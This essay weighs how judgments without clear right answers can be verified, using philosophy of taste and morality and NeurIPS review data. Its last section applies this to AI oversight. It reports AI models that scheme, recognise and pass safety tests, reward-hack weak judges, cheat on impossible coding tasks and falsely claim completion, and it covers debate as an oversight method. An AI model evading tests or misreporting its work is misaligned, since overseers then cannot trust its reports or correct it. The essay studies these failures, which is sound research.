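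David Enoch goes further in *Moral Deference* and *A Defense Of Moral Deference* (2014). He agrees that there is something "fishy" about moral deference, but argues that people have a duty to minimise their risk of acting wrongly, other things being equal, and that this sometimes requires them to defer to a moral expert. Suppose the analyst is right about 90 percent of questions like this one and the council member about 70 percent. If she follows her own judgment when they disagree, she triples the risk of a wrong decision, from 10 percent to 30. Gaining her own understanding doesn't seem to justify exposing other people to that extra risk, particularly as she can vote with the analyst tonight and study the reasons afterwards.

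But Enoch's argument depends on her knowing that the analyst is the better judge, and *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* suggests that people are suspicious of moral deference because it resembles deferring to an equal.

If she and the analyst are equally good at weighing clean air against fairness, deferring saves her ten hours but makes her no more likely to be right, as *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* would lead one to expect. To find out whether they are equals, she would have to use her own judgment to compare their judgments on similar questions.

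## Judgments about which there may be no fact of the matter

If we suppose that the analyst is right about 90 percent of such questions, we assume that they have right answers. The traffic forecast has a right answer, but there may be none to whether cleaner air matters more than the burden on poorer drivers. If there isn't, the council member could never verify the analyst's weighing, because there would be no right answer to check it against.

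People say "there's no right answer" about several different situations:

- **The fact is out of reach.** If the council rejects the charge, nobody will ever learn how far traffic would have fallen. The philosopher David Hume may have meant parts of a 1757 essay ironically, as *Hume and the Standard of Taste* suspects, but nobody can ask him.
- **The truth depends on a standard.** One reader thinks an essay is funny and another thinks it isn't, and each may be right by her own sense of humour.
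- **The options are on a par.** One essay is original but untidy and another is careful but dull. Neither is better, yet they don't seem equal either.
- **A fair procedure makes its result right.** The city has 500 exemptions from the charge and 2,000 equally deserving applicants, so it draws lots. Before the draw, nobody was the right winner.
- **The judgment expresses an attitude.** A councillor who says that the city ought to put clean air first may be committing herself to a policy instead of describing anything.

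One memo can contain several of these, and they leave a reader with different things to verify.

### What a split decision shows

Disagreement is the usual reason for suspecting that a question has no answer. The organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, have twice measured it by sending about a tenth of the submitted papers to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that in 2014 the committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of 166 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that in 2021 they disagreed on 203 of 882, or 23 percent. If the 2021 committees had accepted the same share of papers at random, they would have disagreed on 35 percent. In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

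These results don't show that the quality of a paper is a matter of opinion. On questions that all have right answers, independent readers who are each right 80 percent of the time would still disagree more often than these committees did.

The 2021 organisers asked senior committee members about the papers on which the two committees had disagreed, and received comments on 99. Some papers were borderline, and 48 percent of the responses said there had been no real disagreement. Other splits came from different views of how valuable a contribution was or how serious its limitations were. In a third group, one committee had found a problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof, so at least some of the splits were about matters of fact. The organisers had planned to accept any paper that either committee liked unless the other found a fatal flaw, and they rejected four papers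 for such flaws. In two more cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal.

Cortes and Lawrence tried to measure the subjective part directly. They treated the score that reviewer j gives paper i as a sum,

score = fᵢ + bⱼ + eᵢⱼ,

where f is what all reviewers see in the paper, b is how generous the reviewer is in general, and e is the reviewer's particular opinion of that paper. The variances of the three parts came out at 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Once generosity is removed, then, about half of the variation in scores comes from opinions that other reviewers don't share.

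Cortes and Lawrence call half of this variation subjective, but the model would give the same numbers if every paper had an exact true quality and reviewers made independent mistakes in estimating it. They suggest that some of the variation comes from reviewers giving different weights to clarity, rigour, originality and significance, and they recommend scoring these separately and letting the committee agree on how to combine them. That would make decisions more consistent, but not necessarily more correct, since two committees that accepted papers for having many references would also agree with each other.

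The 2021 organisers also surveyed authors, and co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time. They presumably knew the papers as well as anyone, so missing information is a less likely explanation here. They could still have been using different standards, choosing between papers that were on a par, or misjudging their own work.

### Disagreements without a mistake

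*Faultless Disagreement* (Kölbel) defines a faultless disagreement as a case where one person believes something, another believes the opposite, and neither has made a mistake. For example, Olivia thinks Matisse is a better artist than Picasso, and Felicity disagrees. Both know the paintings well, and it seems that neither would improve her opinions by changing her mind.

A short argument appears to rule this out. If Matisse is better, Felicity believes something untrue, and if he isn't, Olivia does. Believing something untrue is a mistake, so one of them is mistaken. The same reasoning applies to any disagreement.

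One way to avoid the conclusion is to say that Olivia means only that she prefers Matisse, which Felicity can accept. Kölbel objects that this ignores the difference between judging Matisse better and preferring him. Suppose someone thinks on Monday that Matisse is better, looks at more paintings on Tuesday, and changes his mind on Wednesday. He will say that he was wrong about Matisse on Monday, though he was right that he preferred Matisse at the time.

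Kölbel's own solution is to make truth relative to a perspective, so that a person is mistaken when she believes something that is not true in her own perspective. For some subjects, the rules require everyone to agree, so if one person is right that there are 25 chairs in a room, nobody can be right to deny it. The rules for whether sardines are tasty do not require agreement, because the answer depends on how the eater responds to them.

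On this view, verifying somebody's judgment involves two questions that are usually the same. Suppose a teacher marks an essay down as too ornate, and a colleague wants to know whether that is right. She can ask whether it's too ornate by the teacher's standard, which she can judge from how the teacher has marked other essays, even if she loves ornament. Or she can ask whether it's too ornate by her own standard, and then she has to read the essay and decide for herself. If her answer to the second question differs from the teacher's, that doesn't show the teacher was mistaken.

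People can go wrong even about matters of taste. In one of Kölbel's examples, Bob thinks Grace Kelly was prettier than another actress, Mai Zetterling. He might think so because he has forgotten what Zetterling looked like, in which case he could correct his mistake by looking at a photograph of her.

*Disagreement, relativism and doxastic revision* (2014) raises an objection. Disagreement normally gives people a reason to reconsider, and sometimes requires them to, but a faultless disagreement never does, so perhaps it isn't a disagreement at all. If the council member disagrees with an equally reliable analyst about a fact, she should become less confident, but she needn't if both of them can be right.

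### Neither better, worse nor equal

Suppose a philosophy department has to choose between two candidates, Aye and Bea, by the talent in their published work. The appointments committee reads everything, argues for weeks and concludes that neither has shown more talent than the other. Chang (2002) uses this example in *The Possibility of Parity* to question the assumption that if two things can be compared, either one is better or they are equal.

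A choice between careers illustrates why she doubts that such options are equal. Suppose a job as a lawyer is neither better nor worse than a job as a philosopher. If the two were exactly equal, raising the lawyer's salary by $1,000 would make the law job better than the philosophy job, because anything better than one of two equal things is better than the other. But the raise doesn't seem to settle the choice, so the jobs were not equal.

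Many philosophers conclude that the jobs cannot be compared. Chang argues that they can be, and that they stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being on a par. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, that begins with Michelangelo and ends with Talentlessi, who is very bad. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two can be compared. A small difference in one respect surely can't make a comparable pair incomparable, so she works back up the series one step at a time and concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo can be compared too.

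Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, replies that this works like the puzzle about a heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to stop it being a heap, yet removing enough grains does. He argues that "comparable with" is vague in the same way, and that Chang's defence against this charge fails.

Another possibility is that Aye is slightly better and the committee can't tell. Chang answers that the committee's long study is positive evidence that neither candidate is better, not just a failure to find a winner. She adds a case where ignorance seems even less likely. A person who tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea may find that neither tastes better to her, and that a slightly more fragrant tea still wouldn't taste better than the coffee. This case is more convincing because it is hard to see what the taster could be missing, while the candidates' work contains far more to overlook.

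If parity is real, a critic can be right about a flaw without affecting a choice. Suppose the congestion charge and a ban on old vehicles are on a par, and a critic shows that the charge will raise $1,000 a year less than the analyst thought. The charge is slightly worse than it seemed, but that doesn't make the ban better.

### Results that a procedure makes right

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) distinguishes procedures by whether anyone can say what the right result is without using them. If several people share a cake equally, the right result is equal slices, and a reliable way to get it is to have the person who cuts the cake take the last piece. In a criminal trial, the right result is to convict the defendant only if he committed the crime, but no set of rules always achieves this. With a series of fair bets, there is no independently right result. Any final distribution of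 the money is fair as long as everybody joined in voluntarily, nobody cheated and the odds favoured no one. Rawls calls this last case pure procedural justice.

The draw for the 500 exemptions is similar. An observer can verify it by checking that each applicant had one ticket and that nobody tampered with the draw. She doesn't have to weigh anything, and after these checks there is no further question about whether the right people won.

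She does need a record of the draw, because she can't tell from the list of winners alone whether a fair draw took place. Rawls insists that somebody must actually carry out the fair procedure, and that it is not enough that one could have produced the result. If two gamblers started with $100 each and now have $160 and $40, they may have made fair bets, or one may have robbed the other. A trustworthy record of the bets is a certificate in the sense used for algorithms, although here it certifies a history.

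Somebody also had to judge that a lottery was appropriate. If some applicants were night-shift cleaners with no bus home and others just liked driving, the city should probably have put the cleaners first. Even the choice between kinds of procedural justice can depend on a moral theory. Rawls points out that a utilitarian has an independent standard for judging any distribution, which is how much satisfaction it produces, so she would not accept that every outcome of fair bets is fair.

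Like the draw, a council vote on the charge follows rules and produces a binding result. But it is closer to a trial in that a councillor can say a year later that the council made a mistake, which nobody could sensibly say about an honest lottery. Checking the count shows that the decision is valid, but not whether it was a good one.

### Judgments that express plans

Expressivists hold that moral and other evaluative judgments express attitudes. In A. J. Ayer's version, "Grace Kelly is prettier" expresses a preference and has no logical relations with other statements, so two people cannot strictly disagree about it. Simon Blackburn developed a version in which such judgments can contradict each other. Allan Gibbard, in *Concepts of Concepts as Normative*, describes normative beliefs as states of planning, or more generally as restrictions on such states. On this view, an analyst who concludes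 that the city ought to adopt the charge has roughly decided to adopt it if ever in the city's position.

Even if a plan is not true or false, it may still be possible to verify it, because expressivists who allow evaluative judgments to contradict each other also have to allow for mistakes. Kölbel shows this with a version of the argument about Matisse that doesn't use the word "true". It needs only the principle that if something is not so, it's a mistake to judge that it is. A person who judges that the city should adopt the charge must then think that anyone who judges the opposite is mistaken. Gibbard welcomes this conclusion. According to *Convergence in Plan* (2018), he emphasizes that disagreements in plan are as profound as disagreements in ordinary belief.

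To find out whether the analyst is right, the council member has to decide whether to adopt the same plan, which takes the same weighing as before. She could try to replace this with a factual question, such as what people would decide if they were calm and well informed. However, a review of Gibbard's lectures, *Reconciling Our Aims*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that this would not make the matter straightforwardly empirical on his view, because which conditions are ideal for judging is itself a question about what to plan.

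### What is left for the evaluator to do

| Situation | Checking | Ranking | Spotting flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fact is out of reach | Covers the evidence and the arithmetic | May be accurate, but nobody can confirm it in this case | Finds bad evidence and reasoning |
| The truth depends on a standard | Works for parts of the standard that someone spells out | Reports a person's standard, sometimes wrongly | Finds failures by the author's own standard |
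| The options are on a par | Covers the facts about each option | Produces an order that does not exist | Finds real flaws that may not affect the choice |
| A procedure settles the result | Complete, given a fair procedure and a record | Has no better or worse result to find | Finds breaches of the procedure |
| The judgment expresses a plan | Covers the facts that the plan relies on | Shows which plan the evaluator would adopt | Finds factual errors and conflicts between plans |

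The table supports the idea that the factual and procedural parts of a judgment can still be checked. For example, the memo's revenue figure conflicts with its traffic forecast whatever morality turns out to be. Only the result of a lottery or something like it can be checked completely, and even then only by assuming that the procedure was fair.

With no fact to get right, a ranking of plans does little more than report somebody's preferences, however quick and consistent it is. A ranking can be informative about a fact that nobody can reach, since people who have ranked past traffic forecasts well are probably worth listening to about a forecast that nobody will ever test. When options are on a par, a ranking may not even report a preference. A committee member who has to choose between Aye and Bea may pick one without preferring either, and her vote will look the same as a considered one.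 The Bradley-Terry model places everything on one line, so it would treat the two as equal and wrongly predict that a slight improvement to Aye's work would decide the choice.

Rankings also seem to carry less information among good work than across all work. At the 2021 conference, the two committees picked out 29 and 25 papers for talks or special attention, and agreed on only 3. They based these choices partly on how widely a paper would appeal. For the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence compared reviewers' scores with a measure of each paper's citations seven years later. The correlation was 0.22 for the rejected papers they could trace and 0.05, indistinguishable from zero, for accepted ones. Citations are a crude measure of quality, and the narrower range of scores among accepted papers would weaken the correlation anyway. Still, Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were better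 at identifying weak papers than strong ones.

Counting only failures by the author's own standards as flaws would be too strict, since an incorrect proof is flawed even if its author has no objection to incorrect proofs. For weights, though, the restriction makes sense. Suppose the analyst opposed higher bus fares last year because of the burden on poorer residents, and now gives a similar burden almost no weight. A critic can point out the conflict without saying how much the burden should count. But the analyst can resolve the conflict by changing either view, so the criticism doesn't show which was wrong. It also doesn't apply to someone who has never cared about poorer residents.

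### The key in the barrel

Sometimes a fact confirms a judgment of taste. In *Of the Standard of Taste*, Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a large cask. One says it is good apart from a slight taste of leather, and the other says it is good apart from a taste of iron. People laugh at them both. When somebody empties the cask, there is an old key at the bottom with a leather thong tied to it.

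The key proves that iron and leather had been in the wine, so the men very likely did taste them. It also suggests that each man missed what the other noticed. It doesn't prove that the wine was good, which was the main part of both verdicts. It also doesn't prove that a trace of leather makes wine worse, so someone who enjoyed the leather could look at the key and keep his opinion.

So the key confirms the men's perception but is no evidence for or against their evaluation. Similarly, a reader might say that an essay's fourth paragraph feels like padding, and the author's notes might show that she added it to reach the word count. The notes would confirm that the reader recognized padding, but not that the essay would be better without the paragraph.

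Hume believes that critics have an equivalent of the key. They can show a bad critic a general principle of good writing, illustrate it with works he already admires, and prove that it applies to the work he has misjudged. He must then admit that the fault is his. *Hume and the Standard of Taste* objects that producing a rule is not much like finding a key, because somebody has to accept the rule first. Also, in the story two men are right and the majority who mock them are wrong, whereas Hume's principles correct a critic for departing from what people generally admire.

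For Hume, the standard of taste is the joint verdict of good judges, who have strong sense, delicate perception, practice, experience of comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. He says that who counts as a good judge is a question "of fact, not of sentiment", which would give an outsider something to investigate. But he allows for differences between good judges that no standard can settle. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, without being wrong at any age.

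In *The Critique of Judgement*, Kant denies that anyone else's verdict or any rule can settle whether something is beautiful. If a play displeases him, he says, he will stop his ears when its author cites famous critics to prove that it obeys every rule. Similarly, a cook may point out that a diner likes every ingredient in a dish, but the diner still has to taste it. A hundred people who praise a poem can make Kant wonder whether he has read enough poetry, but they can't show him that it is beautiful. Yet a person who calls something beautiful claims that everyone should agree, which she doesn't do when she merely likes a smell.

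Hume and Kant are closer than this makes them sound, because Hume's bad critic also has to recognise the principle at work in poems he already loves. But Hume thinks the critic must then concede, while Kant thinks he must go back and look at the poem.

If Kant is right, verifying a critic's verdict takes as much work as reaching it, as with the teacher's mark, but judging a poem still takes much less work than writing it. Suppose a poet spends a month on a poem, and a critic reads it for five minutes and calls it beautiful. Verifying the verdict takes another five minutes of reading, as long as the critic spent but a tiny fraction of the poet's month.

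### Recognising prose one could not write

*The Future of Facts* sorts the gaps between producing and verifying into factual, computational and aesthetic ones. The factual gap is between recognising a name and recalling it, and a sudoku illustrates the computational gap. In the aesthetic case, people can recognise the brilliance of Shakespeare's prose without being able to explain it, let alone write it. Language models likewise sometimes prefer stronger models' output to their own.

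The paper measures only the factual gap, and its method relies on established right answers, which the aesthetic gap is missing. A model gets credit for verifying if it accepts right answers and rejects plausible wrong ones more accurately than it would by always giving the more likely reply. The wrong answers must be plausible because it is much easier to reject "Banana" as the capital of France than "London". Preferring *Hamlet* to the back of a shampoo bottle is similarly easy. A harder test would give a reader a page of Shakespeare and a page by a skilled imitator, without names. Passing would show that she can recognise Shakespeare, but it would not show that his page was better unless somebody had already established that.

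Reading a play takes an evening and writing one takes far longer, so there is certainly an asymmetry of appreciation. Whether there is also an asymmetry of verification depends on what the reader could get wrong in admiring the play. If Hume's judges set the standard, she can be wrong about the play's quality, and she verifies it whenever her admiration reliably matches theirs. If the truth depends on her own standard, she verifies that the play is good by that standard, and perhaps nobody could do so better. If calling the play brilliant only expresses her admiration, she has confirmed only that she admires it.

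The same doubt applies if the council member recognises a good weighting instead of working one out. Her feeling that the analyst's weighting is right gives her quick evidence of what she values, but it is evidence of what the city should do only if her feelings about weightings tend to be correct.

### The moral realist's reply

A moral realist, who believes that there are moral facts, would say that there is a right answer about the charge even if the council never finds it. She can use Kölbel's first argument about Matisse against him. Either clean air outweighs the burden on poorer drivers or it doesn't, so one side is wrong. Careful reviewers on the NeurIPS committees split over papers that contained incorrect proofs, so people can persistently disagree even when there is a right answer.

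Kölbel's main complaint about the plainest kind of realism is that it treats all subjects alike. When two people disagree about how many people are in a room, they assume that somebody has miscounted, but they don't assume that anybody is mistaken when they disagree about whether sardines taste good. A moral realist can accept this and be a relativist about taste in food. She can point out that people argue about congestion charges as if somebody were mistaken, by giving reasons and expecting them to matter. Hume drew a similar line when he excused ancient poets for their strange customs but thought that their tolerance of cruelty made their poems worse. Kölbel includes moral value among the subjects where faultless disagreement may be possible, so he might reply that the way people argue could rest on an error.

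A milder realist says that both people may have judged faultlessly and one is still wrong. Kölbel finds it puzzling that one of them could end up with a false belief if neither ignored evidence or reasoned badly. The realist can reply that misleading symptoms sometimes lead a good doctor to a wrong diagnosis. This reply helps only partly, because another test could correct the doctor, while in the two people's disagreement there is supposed to be no evidence left to collect.

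Kölbel reports a practical reason, from the philosopher Huw Price, to side with the realist in debate. Price argues that people exchange reasons because they assume that a disagreement means somebody is mistaken. A councillor who thinks that both sides may be right about fairness has less reason to listen, and may never hear that the last bus leaves before the cleaners finish work. This is a good argument for continuing the discussion, but it is not evidence that the discussion has a right answer.

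The council member has to weigh clean air against fairness whether or not the realist is right, because she needs a view of her own before she can vote. But whether the realist is right affects how she should respond if an equally competent analyst disagrees with her. If there is a fact of the matter, the disagreement is a reason to doubt herself and look again. If the truth depends on each person's standard, she can keep her view and accept that the analyst has made no mistake. If adopting the charge and rejecting it are on a par, there is no better option to find, so looking again will not help.

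## Supervising AI systems on work that calls for judgment

The council has one memo to evaluate, and one of its members could spend 27 hours on it. AI companies need verdicts on far more work than that, and they train their models on the verdicts. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's responses, and a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer. The company then trains the first model to produce responses that the second predicts people will like. This works only if people can tell good work from bad, and it saves them effort only if judging the work is easier than doing it themselves.

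Human judgment enters at every stage of training, from choosing the data to overseeing models at work, as Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, point out. They list five bottlenecks in human supervision:

- People's judgments are biased and depend on context.
- Their values differ.
- Their time and attention are limited.
- They are limited in how well they can reason about what would have happened otherwise.
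- They struggle to verify work beyond their own expertise.

Hiring more supervisors would relieve the shortage of time but do little to resolve differences in values, because a larger staff would still disagree about how important fairness is.

### Leike's case that evaluation is easier

In 2022 Jan Leike, then working on OpenAI's approach to alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), argued that evaluation is easier than generation in many domains. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* starts with formal problems, as Wei later did, but most of its examples are less exact. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match they could never play in. Shoppers can compare two phones, including how nice they are to hold, without being able to build one. Companies evaluate employees in much less time than the employees spend working, and promotions would be random if those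 evaluations contained no information.

Leike's example from academic research is closest to the memo. Writing a paper for the NeurIPS conference takes more than 1,000 hours, while four three-hour reviews take 12. Yet separate committees agreed on 77 percent of decisions to accept or reject a paper, and on 94 percent of decisions about whether a paper deserved a talk or special attention.

Chance could explain much of this agreement. Accepting the same share of papers at random would have produced 65 percent agreement. The 94 percent probably includes all the papers that neither committee singled out. The 2021 committees singled out so few that choosing the same numbers at random would also have given about 94 percent.

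The reviewers were also deciding which papers to accept, which takes less work than finding out whether each paper is right. Medical reviewers missed about two thirds of the major errors that researchers had planted. So Leike's comparison of hours shows a large asymmetry for sorting papers, but not how long it would take to verify one.

Leike himself gives exceptions to the asymmetry. Buyers can't tell whether a nutritional supplement works without expensive laboratory equipment, so poor supplements flood the market. He also warns that work is harder to evaluate if its author is hiding something. If a reviewer suspects that a program contains a hidden trap, and so can't safely run it, writing a new program might be easier than finding the trap, even though programs are usually among the easier things to verify.

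### Tasks that people judge badly

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute examine a plan to have AI systems do alignment research, with each generation helping to establish that the next is safe. The research would produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is not scheming, or covertly pursuing a hidden goal. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if the AI systems doing the research are not scheming and nobody is sabotaging the work.

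Research tasks range from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on the answers. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, but some are still easy to supervise. For example, people can tell whether a photo contains a bus even if they can't define exactly what makes the answer right. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when human judgment about it is systematically flawed. Adding reviewers and taking the majority view helps if their mistakes are unrelated, but if they tend to make the same mistake, a larger majority only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

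Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether. They gave up this idea after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. They could correct the mistake because they could keep testing their ideas. But people may discover that a safety assessment was mistaken only after the developer has released a dangerous model.

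Developers can't safely put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does. They rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much the results reveal about the powerful model. Similarly, the council member has to ask whether a study of another city applies to her own.

### Ten papers with one assumption

Suppose ten papers each test a new model in a different way, and none finds any sign of scheming. Before the tests, the model was as likely to be scheming as not. The tests never flag a model that isn't scheming, and each catches a scheming model half the time, unless the model recognizes the test and behaves well to pass it. A scheming model has a 10 percent chance of recognizing each test. (All these figures are invented.) Each test will therefore miss a scheming model 55 percent of the time, and each paper can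 accurately report that rate.

The combined meaning of the ten results depends on whether the tests can fail for the same reason. If the model's chances of recognising each test are independent, a schemer will pass all ten with probability 0.55^10, or about 0.25 percent. Suppose instead that one clue reveals all the tests. Out of 1,000 schemers, 100 will notice the clue and pass everything, and about one of the other 900 will pass all ten by luck.

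| | Unrelated chances of recognition | One clue gives away every test |
|---|---|---|
| Schemers out of 1,000 that pass all ten tests | 2.5 | 101 |
| Chance that a model that passes is scheming | 0.25% | 9.2% |
| The same chance after ten more such tests | 0.0006% | 9.1% |

A reviewer who reads the papers one at a time will find the same 55 percent in each, whichever column is true. Even if every paper is correct and passes review, the safety assessment can understate the danger by a factor of more than 30. Ten more papers would hardly help if the model can recognize their tests by the same clue. Working on the shared assumption would help much more. If researchers could cut the chance that the model notices the clue from 10 percent to 1 percent, the original ten papers would leave a 1.1 percent chance of scheming.

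This example is easier than a real assessment because the shared assumption is known. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all take for granted the same theory of how models behave, without anyone noticing. The AI systems that write the papers may share training data, and the reviewers may share biases. A reviewer has to think of an unstated assumption herself, just as she would have to think of the suburban traffic missing from the memo.

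A developer could make the results easier to combine by asking an AI system to pick out a few key papers. But people would then have to trust its judgment about which papers matter most.

### Why training leaves the errors that reviewers miss

Research by AI models trained on human approval may also contain errors that are harder to find than those in human research. Suppose a model writes 1,000 papers containing 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90 percent of the obvious errors and 10 percent of the subtle ones. They catch half the errors. The developer then trains the model on their verdicts, which removes 45 of the obvious errors but leaves the subtle ones, because reviewers seldom penalised them. The next 1,000 papers contain 55 errors, and reviewers catch only 9 or 10 of them.

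The papers have improved, but reviewers now miss more than four fifths of the errors that remain. If subtle errors make papers look more impressive, as an overconfident conclusion might, training could also make those errors more common.

An experiment at Google DeepMind shows this happening in mathematics. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model using verdicts from a weaker judge model that had no answer key. The judge's scores kept rising, but the trained model's accuracy peaked at about 73 percent and then fell. The researchers could see the fall because they had the right answers, but a developer training a model to write policy memos would have no such answers and would see only the rising scores.

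Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems that oversell their work and fail to mention problems, mostly on tasks that are large, difficult or hard to check with a program. Bowkis and colleagues cite reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task in 29 percent of samples. Researchers can catch this behaviour easily when they already know the task is impossible.

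AI systems can also make mistakes that a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for. An AI system doing research might, for example, name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model being tested. In the example of the ten papers, a habit like this could leave the clue that spoils all of them.

### Whether measurement can replace judgment

Leike, by then at Anthropic, returned to the subject in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). He reports little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although his team's research on supervising difficult work had focused on them for much of 2025. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks the team has labels for don't benefit from reasoning. That would make sense if the labels people agree on are mostly for questions they can settle at a glance.

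Leike still thinks that AI systems may be able to do alignment research without solving this problem. Researchers have found ways to measure progress in several areas. In automated auditing, for instance, one model tries to provoke another into behaving badly, and a third scores the result. The first AI systems to do this research need only be as good as human researchers, so people should be able to read and understand their work. If the systems have poor taste in what to investigate, they can try many ideas, keep the most interesting findings and replicate them several times. Leike adds that his team spends only a very small fraction of its time on decisions based on taste.

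The argument of Bowkis and colleagues bears on most of this essay, though they do not answer it point by point. They argue that an audit score measures behaviour in the audit, so someone still has to judge what it implies about behaviour elsewhere. They also argue that seemingly crisp work involves many small judgments. An AI system that tests another has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test and how to interpret the results, and these choices affect the larger judgment about safety.

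How long a judgment takes is a poor guide to how much depends on it. In the memo, weighing took 10 of the analyst's 40 hours and determined the recommendation. Replication can expose results that were due to chance, but rerunning ten tests that share a telltale clue would leave the chance of scheming at about 9 percent. Leike's proposals could well make research much faster, but they help less with the final assessment, in which somebody has to combine the findings.

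### Evaluating the work and evaluating its source

Leike argued in 2022 that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to do, even a human researcher who solved the problem would be unable to convince others, and every developer would have to solve it again. This is a good reason to think that people can evaluate some of the work. But the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), notes that the argument is about work by humans. A researcher often has good evidence that a colleague is trying to do good research, but may lack such evidence about an AI system.

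Carlsmith calls this the difference between output-focused and process-focused evaluation. To find out whether a string theory textbook is accurate, a reader can examine the book itself or look into how the professors wrote it. Most real evaluation mixes the two. Evaluating an AI system's process includes studying its behavior on tasks that people can verify, examining its internal workings, and using both to predict how it will behave on other tasks.

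Success on one kind of task can be weak evidence about performance on another, as with the analyst's forecasting record. Bowkis and colleagues make a similar objection to training AI systems on easier tasks and hoping that the skill carries over to harder ones. To measure directly whether it has, someone must be able to evaluate the harder tasks.

Carlsmith also sorts research by how people can evaluate it. In some fields they can use a number, such as a model's error in predicting text. In what he calls normal science, researchers have to interpret their results, but they can make predictions and run more experiments. In conceptual research, which includes philosophy and some political debate, neither experiments nor formal proofs help much. People think, argue and reach a view, but never find out whether it is right. Carlsmith thinks humanity has a fairly weak record of evaluating such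 work.

The weighing in the memo is conceptual in this sense. Carlsmith thinks a case for a model's safety is at least partly conceptual too, because somebody has to fit different kinds of evidence together. He suggests automating empirical research first and using it to develop better ways of evaluating conceptual research. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build AI systems as good as the best human researchers without major conceptual advances that nobody can test. But he admits that experiments on evaluation are harder to run in areas like philosophy, where people agree less about what good work is. A method that helps people evaluate biology might also help them evaluate philosophy, but that would be hard to confirm.

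### Decomposition and debate

One way to help evaluators is to break a judgment into smaller questions, have people or AI systems answer each one, and combine the answers. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some of the smaller questions will themselves be judgments. A safety assessment, for example, might require judging how relevant an experiment on a weaker model is to the new model. They think decomposition is still useful if each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, and that nobody yet knows how often this is true of alignment research. The parts may have to be much easier. If a conclusion depends on five judgments, and a person gets each one right 90 percent of the time and her mistakes are unrelated, she will get all five right only 59 percent of the time. If she could judge the whole question correctly 70 percent of the time, she would do better not to divide it.

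In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, so the judge can rely on each debater to expose the other's mistakes. A debate can also narrow a large question to one disputed point, but, like decomposition and exchanges of critiques, this helps only if that point is easier to judge than the original question.

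Debate has helped human judges on some questions with known answers. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people judged claims about unfamiliar science and technology. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken view of the topic. Reading a debate between two AI systems raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, but hearing from a single AI adviser that argued for one answer did not help. When AI models were the judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though that fall could have been due to chance.

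*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) likewise found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser.

Kenton and colleagues used debate during training, adding a critic that argued against each mathematical solution. Peak accuracy rose from 72.6 to 74.7 percent, compared with 77.3 percent for a model trained with the right answers. More importantly, accuracy no longer dropped after its peak, and the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The researchers had to limit the length of the critic's arguments. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length.

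Human judges are open to similar tricks. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device such as jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. These devices moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. The researchers used only manipulations that had swayed at least one AI judge, so typical manipulations may have less effect.

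### Debates without an answer key

Experiments on questions with no agreed answer are rare. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) held debates on 145 subjective questions, drawn from a collection of mostly moral dilemmas. A year later, the group reviewed earlier debate experiments and cited no others that used subjective questions.

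Four models took turns as debaters, and a weaker model judged. Nobody could score the judge's accuracy, but the researchers could see how much its verdicts varied. On a typical question, it chose the same side in about 85 percent of debates, regardless of which models were debating. Carro and colleagues suspect that the judge's prior beliefs played a large part. Or one side may have had the better case, since some of the dilemmas were not very difficult.

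The debaters won more often when they defended the view they had held beforehand. But when another model compared individual arguments without knowing which view each debater had held, it tended to prefer the ones the debaters had made against their own views, and rated them clearer and more relevant. These questions had no answer key, as a mathematics problem might, so the researchers could not tell which of the two measures was the better guide to the truth.

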